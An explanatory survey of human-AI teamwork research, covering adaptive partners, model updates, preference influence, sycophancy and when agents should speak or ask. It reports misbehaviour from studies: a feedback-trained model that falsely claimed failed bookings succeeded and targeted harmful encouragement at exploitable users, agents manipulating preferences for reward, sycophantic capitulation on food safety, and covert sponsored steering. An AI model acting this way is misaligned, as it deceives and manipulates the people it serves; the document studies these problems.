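The partners learned to wait, committing to a salad after the fixed policy did in 86% of games. The agent trained with partners who wait, so it learned to go first, and did so in about 80% of games. When it led, its partner adopted its choice in 84% of games. With one leading and the other following, they no longer chase each other. Biswas and colleagues compare this to the waiting and initiative-taking that *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021) found in human-robot teams.

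NestRL's neural network succeeded with unfamiliar adaptive partners 63% of the time after training only with fixed policies and 82% after nested training. Five other designs also improved. LILI's success rate rose from 44% to 68%, and that of PACE, which explores to identify its partner, rose from 56% to 83%. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the design of the network. But the test favours nested training, because the researchers produced the unfamiliar partners the same way as the training partners.

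The agent was worse at recovering from a bad start. When each partner could make only some of the salads, it learned to pick up an ingredient and see how its partner reacted. If it had picked the wrong one, it switched 61% of the time, but even then it succeeded in only 21% of games.

Twenty-five people then played ten games each with NestRL and with PACE. The teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Results with NestRL improved over the five games of a round, while those with PACE stayed flat. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed playing with it.

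This is good evidence that nested training can help with real people. But PACE had trained only with fixed policies, and in simulation it matched NestRL when it was also given nested training. The human study therefore doesn't show that NestRL's own design is better.

Loftin and Oliehoek's proof still applies to NestRL, which narrows the range of partners, as they recommended, and offers no guarantee outside that range. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt through this kind of reasoning and that they haven't modelled partners at level 3 or above. Problems could start at level 2, because a person who reasons at that level will also expect to lead. If the person reaches for the lettuce while the agent reaches for the potatoes, both may wait for the other to give in, or both may give in at once and switch to the other's salad.

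### The cost of relearning a changed agent

When an agent changes, even for the better, its partner has to relearn what to expect from it. This is easiest to see when the change comes all at once, in a software update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but its remaining errors are now with elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions than before.

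Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where people sorted objects as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. People could also pay for a check that was always right, but they then earned nothing for that object. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, people had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

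After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some people, the updated Marvin made only errors it had also made before, for example only on small blue squares, and their teams did better than teams with no update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and their teams did worse than teams with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate.

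The payments show why. Suppose Marvin is wrong only about blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects. Someone who has learned this earns $3.20 per hundred objects. Now suppose that after an update, Marvin is right about blue squares but wrong about fifteen other objects in every hundred. A person who carries on as before accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. Once they have learned which objects Marvin now gets wrong, they earn $3.40. Compared with before the update, they lose 3 cents per object until they relearn and gain a fifth of a cent per object afterwards, so it takes fifteen objects after relearning to make up for each one handled with outdated expectations.

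Standard training pays no attention to this. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. The new versions were more accurate overall but, depending on the task and the type of program, got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. As a remedy, the researchers added a penalty for new errors:

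total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned. Up to a point, increasing λ reduces accuracy only slightly, but beyond that, each further gain in preservation comes with a larger loss of accuracy.

Later work suggests that people often fail to notice when they need to relearn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which telling people about an update helped repair trust after a failure. But a notice of an update doesn't show people what has changed, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that they will take longer to recover if they can't see how the system's reasoning differs from before.

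Language models change in the same uneven way. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that users might have for a reply. Performance got worse in 23% of cases, and large drops were almost twice as common when the prompt left the requirement unstated. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text. After a change like that, a cook who never thought to ask for short lists, because the model had always given them, might get paragraphs instead.

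Developers also can't easily warn people where the new errors will be. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined questions that were answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, in six pairs of freely downloadable models. No single signal predicted these errors across all types of task, and they weren't simply on the questions where the old model had been least confident.

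An agent that adapts while it works makes frequent small changes to its behavior, which can disrupt what its teammate has learned to expect. If a cook has learned that the agent always serves the finished soups, and it starts clearing the counter because the cook seems to want that, soups may go cold before anyone notices. Even if the agent has read the cook's preference correctly, it may make the team perform worse for a while. Clearing the counter only when no soup is ready would do less harm, because the cook could still rely on the agent to serve.

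## When does adapting to a person become changing what the person wants?

Working with an agent can change what people want as well as how they work. An agent rewarded for satisfying its partner can therefore succeed either by doing what the partner wants or by getting the partner to want something easier to provide.

Suppose an agent and a cook prepare vegetables for ten rounds. Careful work is worth 5 points a round to the cook, and quick work is worth 1. Before the first round, the agent can nudge the cook towards speed, for example by putting a timer on the counter and praising fast finishes. The nudge annoys the cook, which subtracts 2 points. Afterwards, quick work is worth 8 points a round and careful work is still worth 5.

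Without the nudge, ten careful rounds earn 50 points. With it, ten quick rounds earn 10 × 8 − 2 = 78 under the cook's new preferences, but only 10 × 1 − 2 = 8 under the original ones. In this example, the agent has an exact model of the cook's preferences before and after the nudge, so better inference can't determine which total it should maximise.

### Preferences that depend on the agent

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this kind of problem a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. (Micah Carroll also led the 2019 *Overcooked* study.) Each possible preference θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the rule for what happens next covers the preference as well as the state:

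P(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The transition function gives the chance of each next state and preference, given the current ones and the agent's action a_t. The preference, θ, covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they rate an outcome, including beliefs and moods. In the filters described earlier, a preference drifted or flipped by itself, but here the agent's action can change it. The agent influences the person if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

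The definition leaves open which θ should score each round. The obvious choice is the one the person holds in that round, which gives the total

Σ_t R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this. They consider a simple case in which a person has two possible preferences and can't switch back after changing. They prove that, over a long enough period, an agent earns more total reward by influencing the person if this raises its average reward above anything it could achieve otherwise. The nudge gains 3 points a round, so even if the agent first lost 20 points by nudging, it would have a net gain after seven rounds.

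They also work through a version of *Overcooked* in which the cook gets a small bonus for doing jobs they like, and doing a job makes them like it more. A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a cook who likes handling onions collects more bonuses. If the cook starts out preferring plates, a robot that maximises current satisfaction has a reason to block the plates until the cook takes up onions. A robot that maximises the cook's original preference has a reason to keep the cook away from the onions, in case the cook comes to like them. The example ignores the time lost to blocking, which would probably outweigh the bonuses in a real kitchen.

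Training can produce this kind of behaviour in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a small model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to respond to a failed booking by claiming that it had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while treating the rest properly. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit such users, but not how common they are.

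### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of the table applies each one to the cook, assuming that without the agent the cook would keep working carefully and keep preferring to work that way.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Would the agent nudge? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds in each round | Yes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
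| Final | Those the person holds at the end | Yes | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person started with | No | Holds people to old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | No | Gives no credit for improving on them |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the agent may not alter how they develop | No | Rules out teaching and persuasion |
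| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | No | Prevents planning and still allows some influence |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to hold | No | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD first keeps only the policies that score at least as high as having no agent under every possible preference. It then drops any policy if another remaining one scores higher under some preference and no lower under any. The nudge fails the first step because it scores 8 points under the cook's original preferences, compared with 50 for having no agent.

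An objective that avoids this nudge isn't necessarily safe. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that counts only his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts and myopic objectives lead to the same result. A myopic agent will also serve clickbait, because it ignores the reader's later loss of trust.

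Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples support this more strongly for some objectives than for others. They judge the best policy under each objective in five small examples, and six of the objectives produce at least one clearly bad policy. Constrained real-time and ParetoUD produce none, but Carroll and colleagues object that these two often leave the agent with nothing to do. In one example, a personal trainer is not allowed to nudge a tired woman off the couch, and they rate even that as more or less acceptable. Whether these two objectives fail therefore depends on how much useful help one is willing to give up.

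A more general argument covers objectives that nobody has thought of yet. The tired woman dislikes being nudged, but once she is exercising she wants the nudges to continue. Similarly, a man doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but once he believes them he wants more. Carroll and colleagues give both examples the same rewards, actions and transitions. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge the woman but the conspiracy theories should stay hidden from the man therefore needs a formula that uses more information. A fuller description could tell the cases apart, for example by recording whether the theories are true or whether the woman hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could include every such detail for an agent that works in many settings.

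### When persuasion is part of the job

The vegetable example sounds sinister because the nudge makes the cook care less about quality. But the numbers could be the same if "quick work" meant a better way of holding the knife, one that feels awkward for a day and that the cook then prefers for good. Showing a colleague a better method is ordinary teamwork, and people are often glad of it afterwards. An agent that never did this would be a worse teammate, like a table-carrying robot that knew the safer way through the door but didn't show it to its partner.

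Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, so an agent that asks what someone wants may affect the answer just by asking. Trying to keep preferences fixed can also do harm, because anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026).

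Much everyday persuasion also works by giving people information. If the agent points out that roughly chopped carrots make the same soup once blended, the cook may switch to chopping quickly while still caring just as much about the soup. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief like this generally shouldn't count as a change of preference, although an agent could still abuse this kind of influence by lying about the soup. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that deciding which changes an AI should follow requires knowing how they came about.

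### Consent, disclosure and a way back

One way to judge influence is to ask whether the person agreed to it. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, draws on a framework in which consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. The cook's consent to the timer would meet this standard if they had asked for help with speed, knew that they might come to care less about neat carrots, and could stop it. But asking for specific consent to every remark would be a burden, and nobody can be fully informed about what it is like to want something else.

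A person can also consent to conflicting things. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that people consent. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, mainly because they wanted to decide for themselves or worried about bias.

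Disclosure is easier, since the agent only has to say what it is doing, but the evidence for it is discouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 2,012 participants, in which AI models steered shoppers towards sponsored products and few shoppers noticed. It concludes that disclosure rules like those for online shops appear insufficient. Noticing may not help much either. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) could tell that an AI adviser had tailored its case to them, and they still moved towards its recommendation. That paper recommends that advisers reveal what outcome they favour, whose objective it serves and how personal information shaped the argument. If an agent tells a cook that the restaurant's owner wants more soups per hour, the cook can at least raise any objection with the owner.

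An influence can be fully reversible and still persist, as the conspiracy example shows. The man would return to his old preferences as soon as the AI stopped showing him the theories, but he no longer wants it to stop. Reversibility protects people only if they sometimes spend time without the influence, perhaps because the agent puts the timer away for a week and then asks the cook which way of working they preferred.

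Even that relies on the person's later opinion, which can be a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In roughly 50 cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts that the AI had validated. They often acted on these beliefs, and most went on believing them. In another 50 or so, people had sent personal messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once, with one commenting "it wasn't me". The study could detect regret only when people expressed it in the same conversation, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later. But a person's approval of an influence is weak evidence in its favour if the influence has changed the beliefs they would use to judge it.

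Kanwal and Tran therefore combine later endorsement with other limits. The agent must not make factual errors worse, and it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. It must also stay within a budget for influence. In each round, the designer measures how far the person's preferences are from where they would have been under some baseline, and the total across rounds must stay below the budget. After the nudge, the cook values quick work 7 points more than before. Over ten rounds, that uses 70 points of the budget, while a nudge that wore off after two rounds would use only 14. A useful lesson that sticks would also use 70, so Kanwal and Tran suggest a different baseline for teaching, such as the change a human tutor would bring about. They leave designers to choose the size of the budget and most of the other numbers.

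### Giving way to a mistaken user

An agent can also adapt too much. Suppose the cook wants to put dried kidney beans straight into a slow cooker. The agent explains that the beans are poisonous unless they are boiled first. The cook insists, and the agent agrees the third time the cook asks. The cook can decide how neatly to chop the carrots, but insisting doesn't make the beans safe. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy.

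Sycophancy is more likely in long conversations. *SPINE* (2026) counts a model as giving in only if it first stated the correct position, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. Every model it tested gave in more often over more turns of pressure, though some later returned to the correct position. The paper suggests that models are trained to refuse to endorse stereotypes but get no equivalent training in standing by facts. *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reports that 94% of the failures its judges cited came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most replies in a long conversation come after the first.

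Remembering the user can also make a model's advice too agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and asked five models for personal advice, with and without a profile of each person. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Conversations unrelated to the user also increased it by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect may come from the length of the context.

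Stored notes seem to cause more sycophancy than the conversations themselves. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found this when it compared three memory systems with plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes. One remedy it proposes is to include the assistant's replies in that step. A note that the cook thinks beans need no boiling might then also include the assistant's correction.

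An AI also influences people when it gives way to them, because people who hear that they are right become surer of it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as likely to distort someone's beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. A developer who trains an AI on such ratings could end up rewarding it both for nudging people and for giving way to them.

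In *FIGS*, a prompt telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but seven of them then failed more often to give support when it was warranted. A kitchen agent with such a prompt might hold its position on the beans but also start correcting the cook's taste in carrots.

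## When is a message worth the interruption?

An agent should interrupt a cook who is about to serve unboiled kidney beans. It shouldn't interrupt to comment on every carrot, even if all its comments are correct. What separates the two cases is the value of information, meaning how much better the outcome is likely to be if the cook knows. The agent has to compare this with the interruption cost, which is the time, attention or goodwill that a message takes from the person who receives it. For a simple warning, the comparison is

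speak if P(the person doesn't know) × loss from not knowing > interruption cost

### Speaking now, waiting or staying silent

Suppose the agent notices that the oven has broken. There is a 30% chance that the cook doesn't know, and a cook who doesn't know will lose ten minutes filling trays for a cold oven. If the agent says nothing, the cook therefore loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. If the agent speaks now, the cook, who is counting portions, will lose 2 minutes by having to start again, so speaking now is better than saying nothing.

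The agent can also wait until the cook has finished counting, when a message would cost only half a minute. The danger is that the cook will already have filled the trays by then. If *r* is the chance that the message comes too late, waiting costs

0.5 + *r* × 3

At a 20% risk, waiting loses 1.1 minutes and is the best choice. At a 60% risk, it loses 2.3 minutes, so the agent should speak now. The two options lose the same amount of time at a 50% risk.

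The best choice also depends on how likely the cook is to know already. In the table, the risk of being too late stays at 20%, and each value is the average time lost, in minutes.

| Chance that the cook doesn't know | Stay silent | Speak now | Wait for the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.5** | 2 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | **1.1** |
| 90% | 9 | **2** | 2.3 |

With these numbers, the agent should stay silent if the chance is below about 6%, speak at once if it is above 75%, and wait in between.

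The risk of waiting depends on when a message will stop being useful. *FLUID* (2026), which evaluates assistants that guide people through tasks, gives each message a window. The window opens at the first sign of need, or when the user finishes speaking, and closes when the message can no longer help. In the oven example, the window opens when the heating fails and closes when the cook has filled the trays. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes a similar rule for reminders. The assistant reminds someone only if the deadline is within a set period, the matter is still open, and the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. The rule requires more than relevance because an assistant that mentions everything relevant sends constant notifications.

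An agent may also be able to make its interruptions less disruptive. In a test, *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent for group conversations, either spoke up or raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. People rated it 3.57 on average for "not intrusive" when it spoke up and 4.70 when it raised a hand. They always tried the hand second, though, so they may have just got used to the agent. A less disruptive signal seems especially useful in groups, where a message draws everyone's attention, as *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out. If announcing the broken oven takes two minutes from each of three cooks, they lose six minutes in total, and the agent would do better to say nothing.

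### From email to teams

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut had learned from about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz gave a utility between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The expected utility of acting is then

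*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, not wanted)

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. The two formulas give equal values at some threshold probability, and the program should act when the probability is higher than that. The threshold depends on the circumstances. It rises when someone is deep in another task, because they lose more from an unwanted calendar window, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

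Horvitz also let the program ask. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants the calendar and 1 otherwise. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it is a small nuisance. LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 80%, and open the calendar if it is above 80%. Horvitz found that people spent more time on long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when a message was long.

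LookOut weighed the interests of a single user. In a team, a message matters because of what it leads a teammate to do. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, built this into a model where several agents share one reward:

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ)

Here *s* is the state, *a* the team's actions, and σ (sigma) its messages. R_Σ is never positive, so a message can't increase the reward by itself. It can only help through R_A, by leading a teammate to act better than they would have otherwise.

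Planning is much harder when sending a message carries a penalty. Without a penalty, team members can tell each other everything they see, and planning for the team is about as hard as planning for a single agent with a partial view. With one, the worst cases are as hard as when the team can't communicate at all. The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially or faster with their size, so practical systems use shortcuts.

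One shortcut comes from STEAM, a program that Tambe developed in 1997 to coordinate teams of agents. When an agent learns that the team has reached a goal, it tells the others if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ (tau) is the probability that some teammates don't know, C_mt is the cost if they carry on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. This is the same rule as for the oven, where 0.3 × 10 is greater than 2.

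Pynadath and Tambe tested the shortcut on two simulated helicopters crossing enemy territory. An armed escort flies ahead and destroys a radar station. A transport helicopter follows close to the ground at half speed to avoid the radar, and speeds up once it sees that the radar is gone or hears so from the escort. The researchers varied the penalty for sending a message and how easily the transport could see the radar's destruction. They compared each rule with a policy that calculates, when the escort destroys the radar, whether the benefit of a message would outweigh the penalty.

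| Rule for the escort | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low assumed cost of carrying on | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium assumed cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM did much better on average than either fixed rule. It still lost points because it considered only the penalty for sending a message and the visibility, while the best choice also depends on how far the transport still has to go. When most of the journey is still ahead, a message is worth sending even if the penalty is high.

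An exhaustive search of all possible policies then found that when the transport had a good chance of seeing the explosion, the escort did best by waiting one step and sending the message only if the transport was still flying slowly. Nobody had programmed this strategy. The gain was small, 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, but waiting could help more in the kitchen. Suppose the agent can tell by the time the pause comes whether the cook has noticed the broken oven. It then has to spend the half-minute only in the 30% of cases where the cook hasn't. At a 20% risk of being too late, this lowers the average time lost when the agent waits from 1.1 minutes to 0.75.

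### When the teammate is a person

Unlike the helicopters, people can be distracted by a message or ignore it. *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2013) studies interruptions that people can refuse. In its game, a person and an agent move around a board of 36 squares, each trying to reach a moving target. The pair scores 10 points whenever either reaches a target. The person can see both targets, but the agent sees its own only at the start. The agent can ask the person where its target is, and if the person accepts the interruption, both miss a turn.

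Kamar and colleagues wanted the agent to consider the effect on both partners, because some earlier systems had counted only the benefit to the person and others only the needs of the system. They also wanted it to look ahead, because a short-sighted agent asks whenever the answer is worth more than the lost turn, even if it might gain more by asking two turns later, when it will be less sure where its target is.

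Looking ahead takes a lot of computation if the agent has to consider every combination of moves. The researchers' algorithm separates when to interact from what each partner does alone. With four turns left and one kind of interruption, there are only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of asking and not asking. For each pattern, the algorithm finds each partner's best moves separately and adds their expected scores. The number of patterns still grows exponentially with the number of turns, but the computation needed for an exact solution grows far faster.

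The researchers then collected more than 700 games. People usually accepted interruptions that clearly helped the team and refused those that clearly hurt it. When the effect was small, they were more likely to accept if they believed their partner was a person, although the partner was always a computer. They also overestimated the benefit to themselves and undervalued the benefit to their partner, even though only the joint score counted. A model trained on these games predicted with almost 90% accuracy whether someone would accept an interruption.

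An agent should therefore consider whether the person will act on its message. If the cook ignores half the agent's warnings but loses the two minutes anyway, the expected loss from speaking now about the oven is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 minutes, which is worse than silence. *PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), estimates both whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. It makes these estimates before any slow, compute-heavy reasoning, so staying silent when nothing is wrong takes little computation.

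CommPlan, a framework that Vaibhav Unhelkar, Shen Li and Julie Shah published in 2020, applied such planning to robots that share a workspace with a person. The robot decides during the task whether, when and what to communicate. Its model of the person combines parts learned from data with parts designers specify by hand, because recordings of people working with robots are hard to collect.

### How much does an interruption cost?

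The two minutes is the least certain number in the oven example. A kitchen can time how long it takes to refill trays, but it is harder to measure how an interruption affects someone's concentration, and harder still to measure how it affects their patience with the agent.

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An (2026) surveys research on always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, and finds that two groups of researchers have rarely cited each other. From 1999 to 2017, one group modelled the drawbacks of interruptions carefully but had no assistant capable of making much use of the models. Since 2024, another group has built capable assistants but treated the drawbacks separately. Some count false alarms, and others consider mental load, breaches of etiquette or computing time, but An found no work that combines them.

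Newer designs do list the drawbacks together. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) starts with an action's benefit and subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy. It always includes silence as an option. But someone has to choose the weights that make these penalties comparable. *Time and Space* leaves the designer to fill in both the benefit and the penalty. A designer who can't estimate a penalty can limit the number of questions instead, as the memory system CAPTURE does. This prevents nagging, but the agent can use up its questions on something trivial.

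One survey argues that evaluation is holding the field back. Health apps can learn when to send a prompt by sending prompts at random moments and measuring an outcome that researchers have already validated. A walking app, for instance, could count the steps people take in the next half-hour. A general-purpose assistant has no such outcome to measure. The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for interruptions and tests its scoring method on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The test shows that the scores can distinguish between policies, but it doesn't show how much an interruption disrupts a real person.

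People's opinions about timing are easier to collect. *When Should AI Chime In?* compares the timing of contributions to a group chat with participants' own judgements. These judgements can show that a message came at a bad moment, but not whether the interruption was worse than wasting ten minutes.

### Commands and statements

Once an agent decides to speak, its wording can determine whether the message has any effect. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested this by adding speech to the table-carrying robot that estimates how willing its partner is to adapt. One version could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Another could tell its partner what it knew by saying "I think I know the best way of doing the task." A third, silent version could only insist by turning the table.

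Someone may follow a spoken command but resist a robot that simply pushes, so the robot that gives commands estimates the chance that the person will switch after a command separately from their adaptability. In the version that makes statements, a statement can raise the person's willingness to adapt. Speaking uses up a turn in both versions. Finishing the better way is worth 20 points and finishing the other way is worth 15, and both values fall by a tenth with every turn. After two lost turns, the 20 points have fallen to 16.2, which is still more than an immediate 15, but after three they have fallen to 14.6. The robot should therefore give way if persuasion is likely to take three or more turns.

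The researchers recruited 151 people online. When the robot didn't speak, 60% of participants switched to its way of turning the table, compared with 79% when it made statements and 100% when it gave commands. The differences between commands and each of the other two conditions were statistically significant, but the difference between statements and silence was not. These figures include people who switched after a single disagreement, before the robot had said anything.

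People trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one, with ratings equivalent to within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers couldn't show the same for the robot that made statements, and several participants didn't believe what it said. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". The researchers suspected that "I think" sounded too hesitant, so they tried "I know the best way of doing the task" with 52 more people. This time 90% switched, up from 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and trust was about the same. One participant concluded that the robot was wrong and therefore didn't trust it.

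Agents should still give reasons when they tell people what to do. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite a driving study in which drivers preferred explanations such as "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them, but drove poorly when the car only announced that it was braking. A driver can see the obstacle, but the robot's partner had no way to check its claim, "I know the best way," which hardly counts as a reason. The robot did have a good reason, its sensors' view of the exit, but none of its messages in the experiment mentioned this. In the kitchen, "The oven is broken" gives the cook something to check and leaves them free to choose between the other oven and a cold starter.

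The commanding robot was also right about the table, and nobody had much reason to refuse. The experiment doesn't show what happens to trust when a robot's confident command is wrong.

### When the agent needs to ask

The benefit of asking a question comes from what the agent learns. Suppose the agent is watching for a change in the cook's preference, as in the lunch-rush example. Serving is again worth 6 points if the cook wants speed and −8 if they want a tidy counter, and clearing is worth 0. The table uses the beliefs from the version with a 5% chance of change per round and assumes the cook answers truthfully.

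| What the agent has seen | Belief that the cook wants speed | Expected points without asking | Expected points after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds of soup | 0.98 | 5.72 | 5.88 | 0.16 |
| Then one cleared round | 0.78 | 2.92 | 4.68 | 1.76 |
| Then two | 0.43 | 0 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Then three | 0.16 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If asking a question deducts 1 point, the agent should ask after the first or second cleared round. It doesn't need to ask during the lunch rush, when it is already sure enough to serve, or after three cleared rounds, when it is sure enough to clear. The figures count only the next round. An answer usually stays useful for longer, so it is worth more than the figures show, but its value fades as the cook becomes more likely to have changed their mind again.

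An agent can sometimes find what it needs in an old order, an email or a note, without interrupting anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study the choice between searching and asking when one person oversees several agents. Each agent needs a missing fact to finish its task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, it can search the records or work on parts of the task that don't depend on that fact. It can also send the person a question, which waits in a queue while the agent continues. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the answer first, it withdraws its question.

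A failed search has two possible explanations. Either the answer isn't in the records, or it is there and the agent missed it. Let *p* be the initial probability that the answer is on record, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − α)^k)

If *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure, the chance that the answer is on record drops from 0.60 to 0.43, so the second search has a 0.21 chance of success. The third has a 0.14 chance, the fourth 0.08 and the fifth 0.04, so at some point it makes sense to stop searching.

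When that point comes depends on the penalties for waiting, searching and interrupting. In an example with these probabilities, the agent has no other work left and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and answering takes 1 unit of the person's time. If the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should search once first, and if it is 8, the agent should search three times first.

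After asking, the agent should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (cost of answering + cost of delay / availability) > cost of a search

The part in brackets is what a successful search saves, here 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The fifth search is worth 0.043 × 3 = 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for searching, so the agent should make it. The sixth is worth only 0.07, so the agent should not.

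Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask a person for an answer instead of searching for it. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for a reply, so it may as well search first. An agent with other work can do it while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one case, when the agent is given a single unit of other work, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, even though the agent behaves optimally with or without that work. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how considerate it is.

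### Whose question comes first?

When several agents have questions, no ranking based on each agent's urgency and its chance of finding the answer unaided can always pick the right one for the person to answer. Wang and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose the cook oversees agents that are ordering fish, printing menus and planning the staff rota. The cook is always available, and one search is enough to find an answer if it is on record.

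| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 4 | 75% |
| Menus | 1 | 10% |
| Rota | 0.5 | 0% |

If only the first two agents are waiting, the cook should answer the fish question first, because the total expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering the menu question first. The menu agent will probably fail to find its own answer and have to wait one more period, but that adds only 1 to the cost. When the rota agent is also waiting, the cook should answer the menu question first, at an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with the fish. If the cook started with the fish, the other two agents would probably both still need an answer. If the cook starts with the menus, there is a 75% chance that the fish agent finds its own answer meanwhile, in which case the cook can answer the rota question next.

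Nothing about the fish or the menus has changed, so a score that depends only on the agent's own task would rank them the same way both times and must be wrong in one case.

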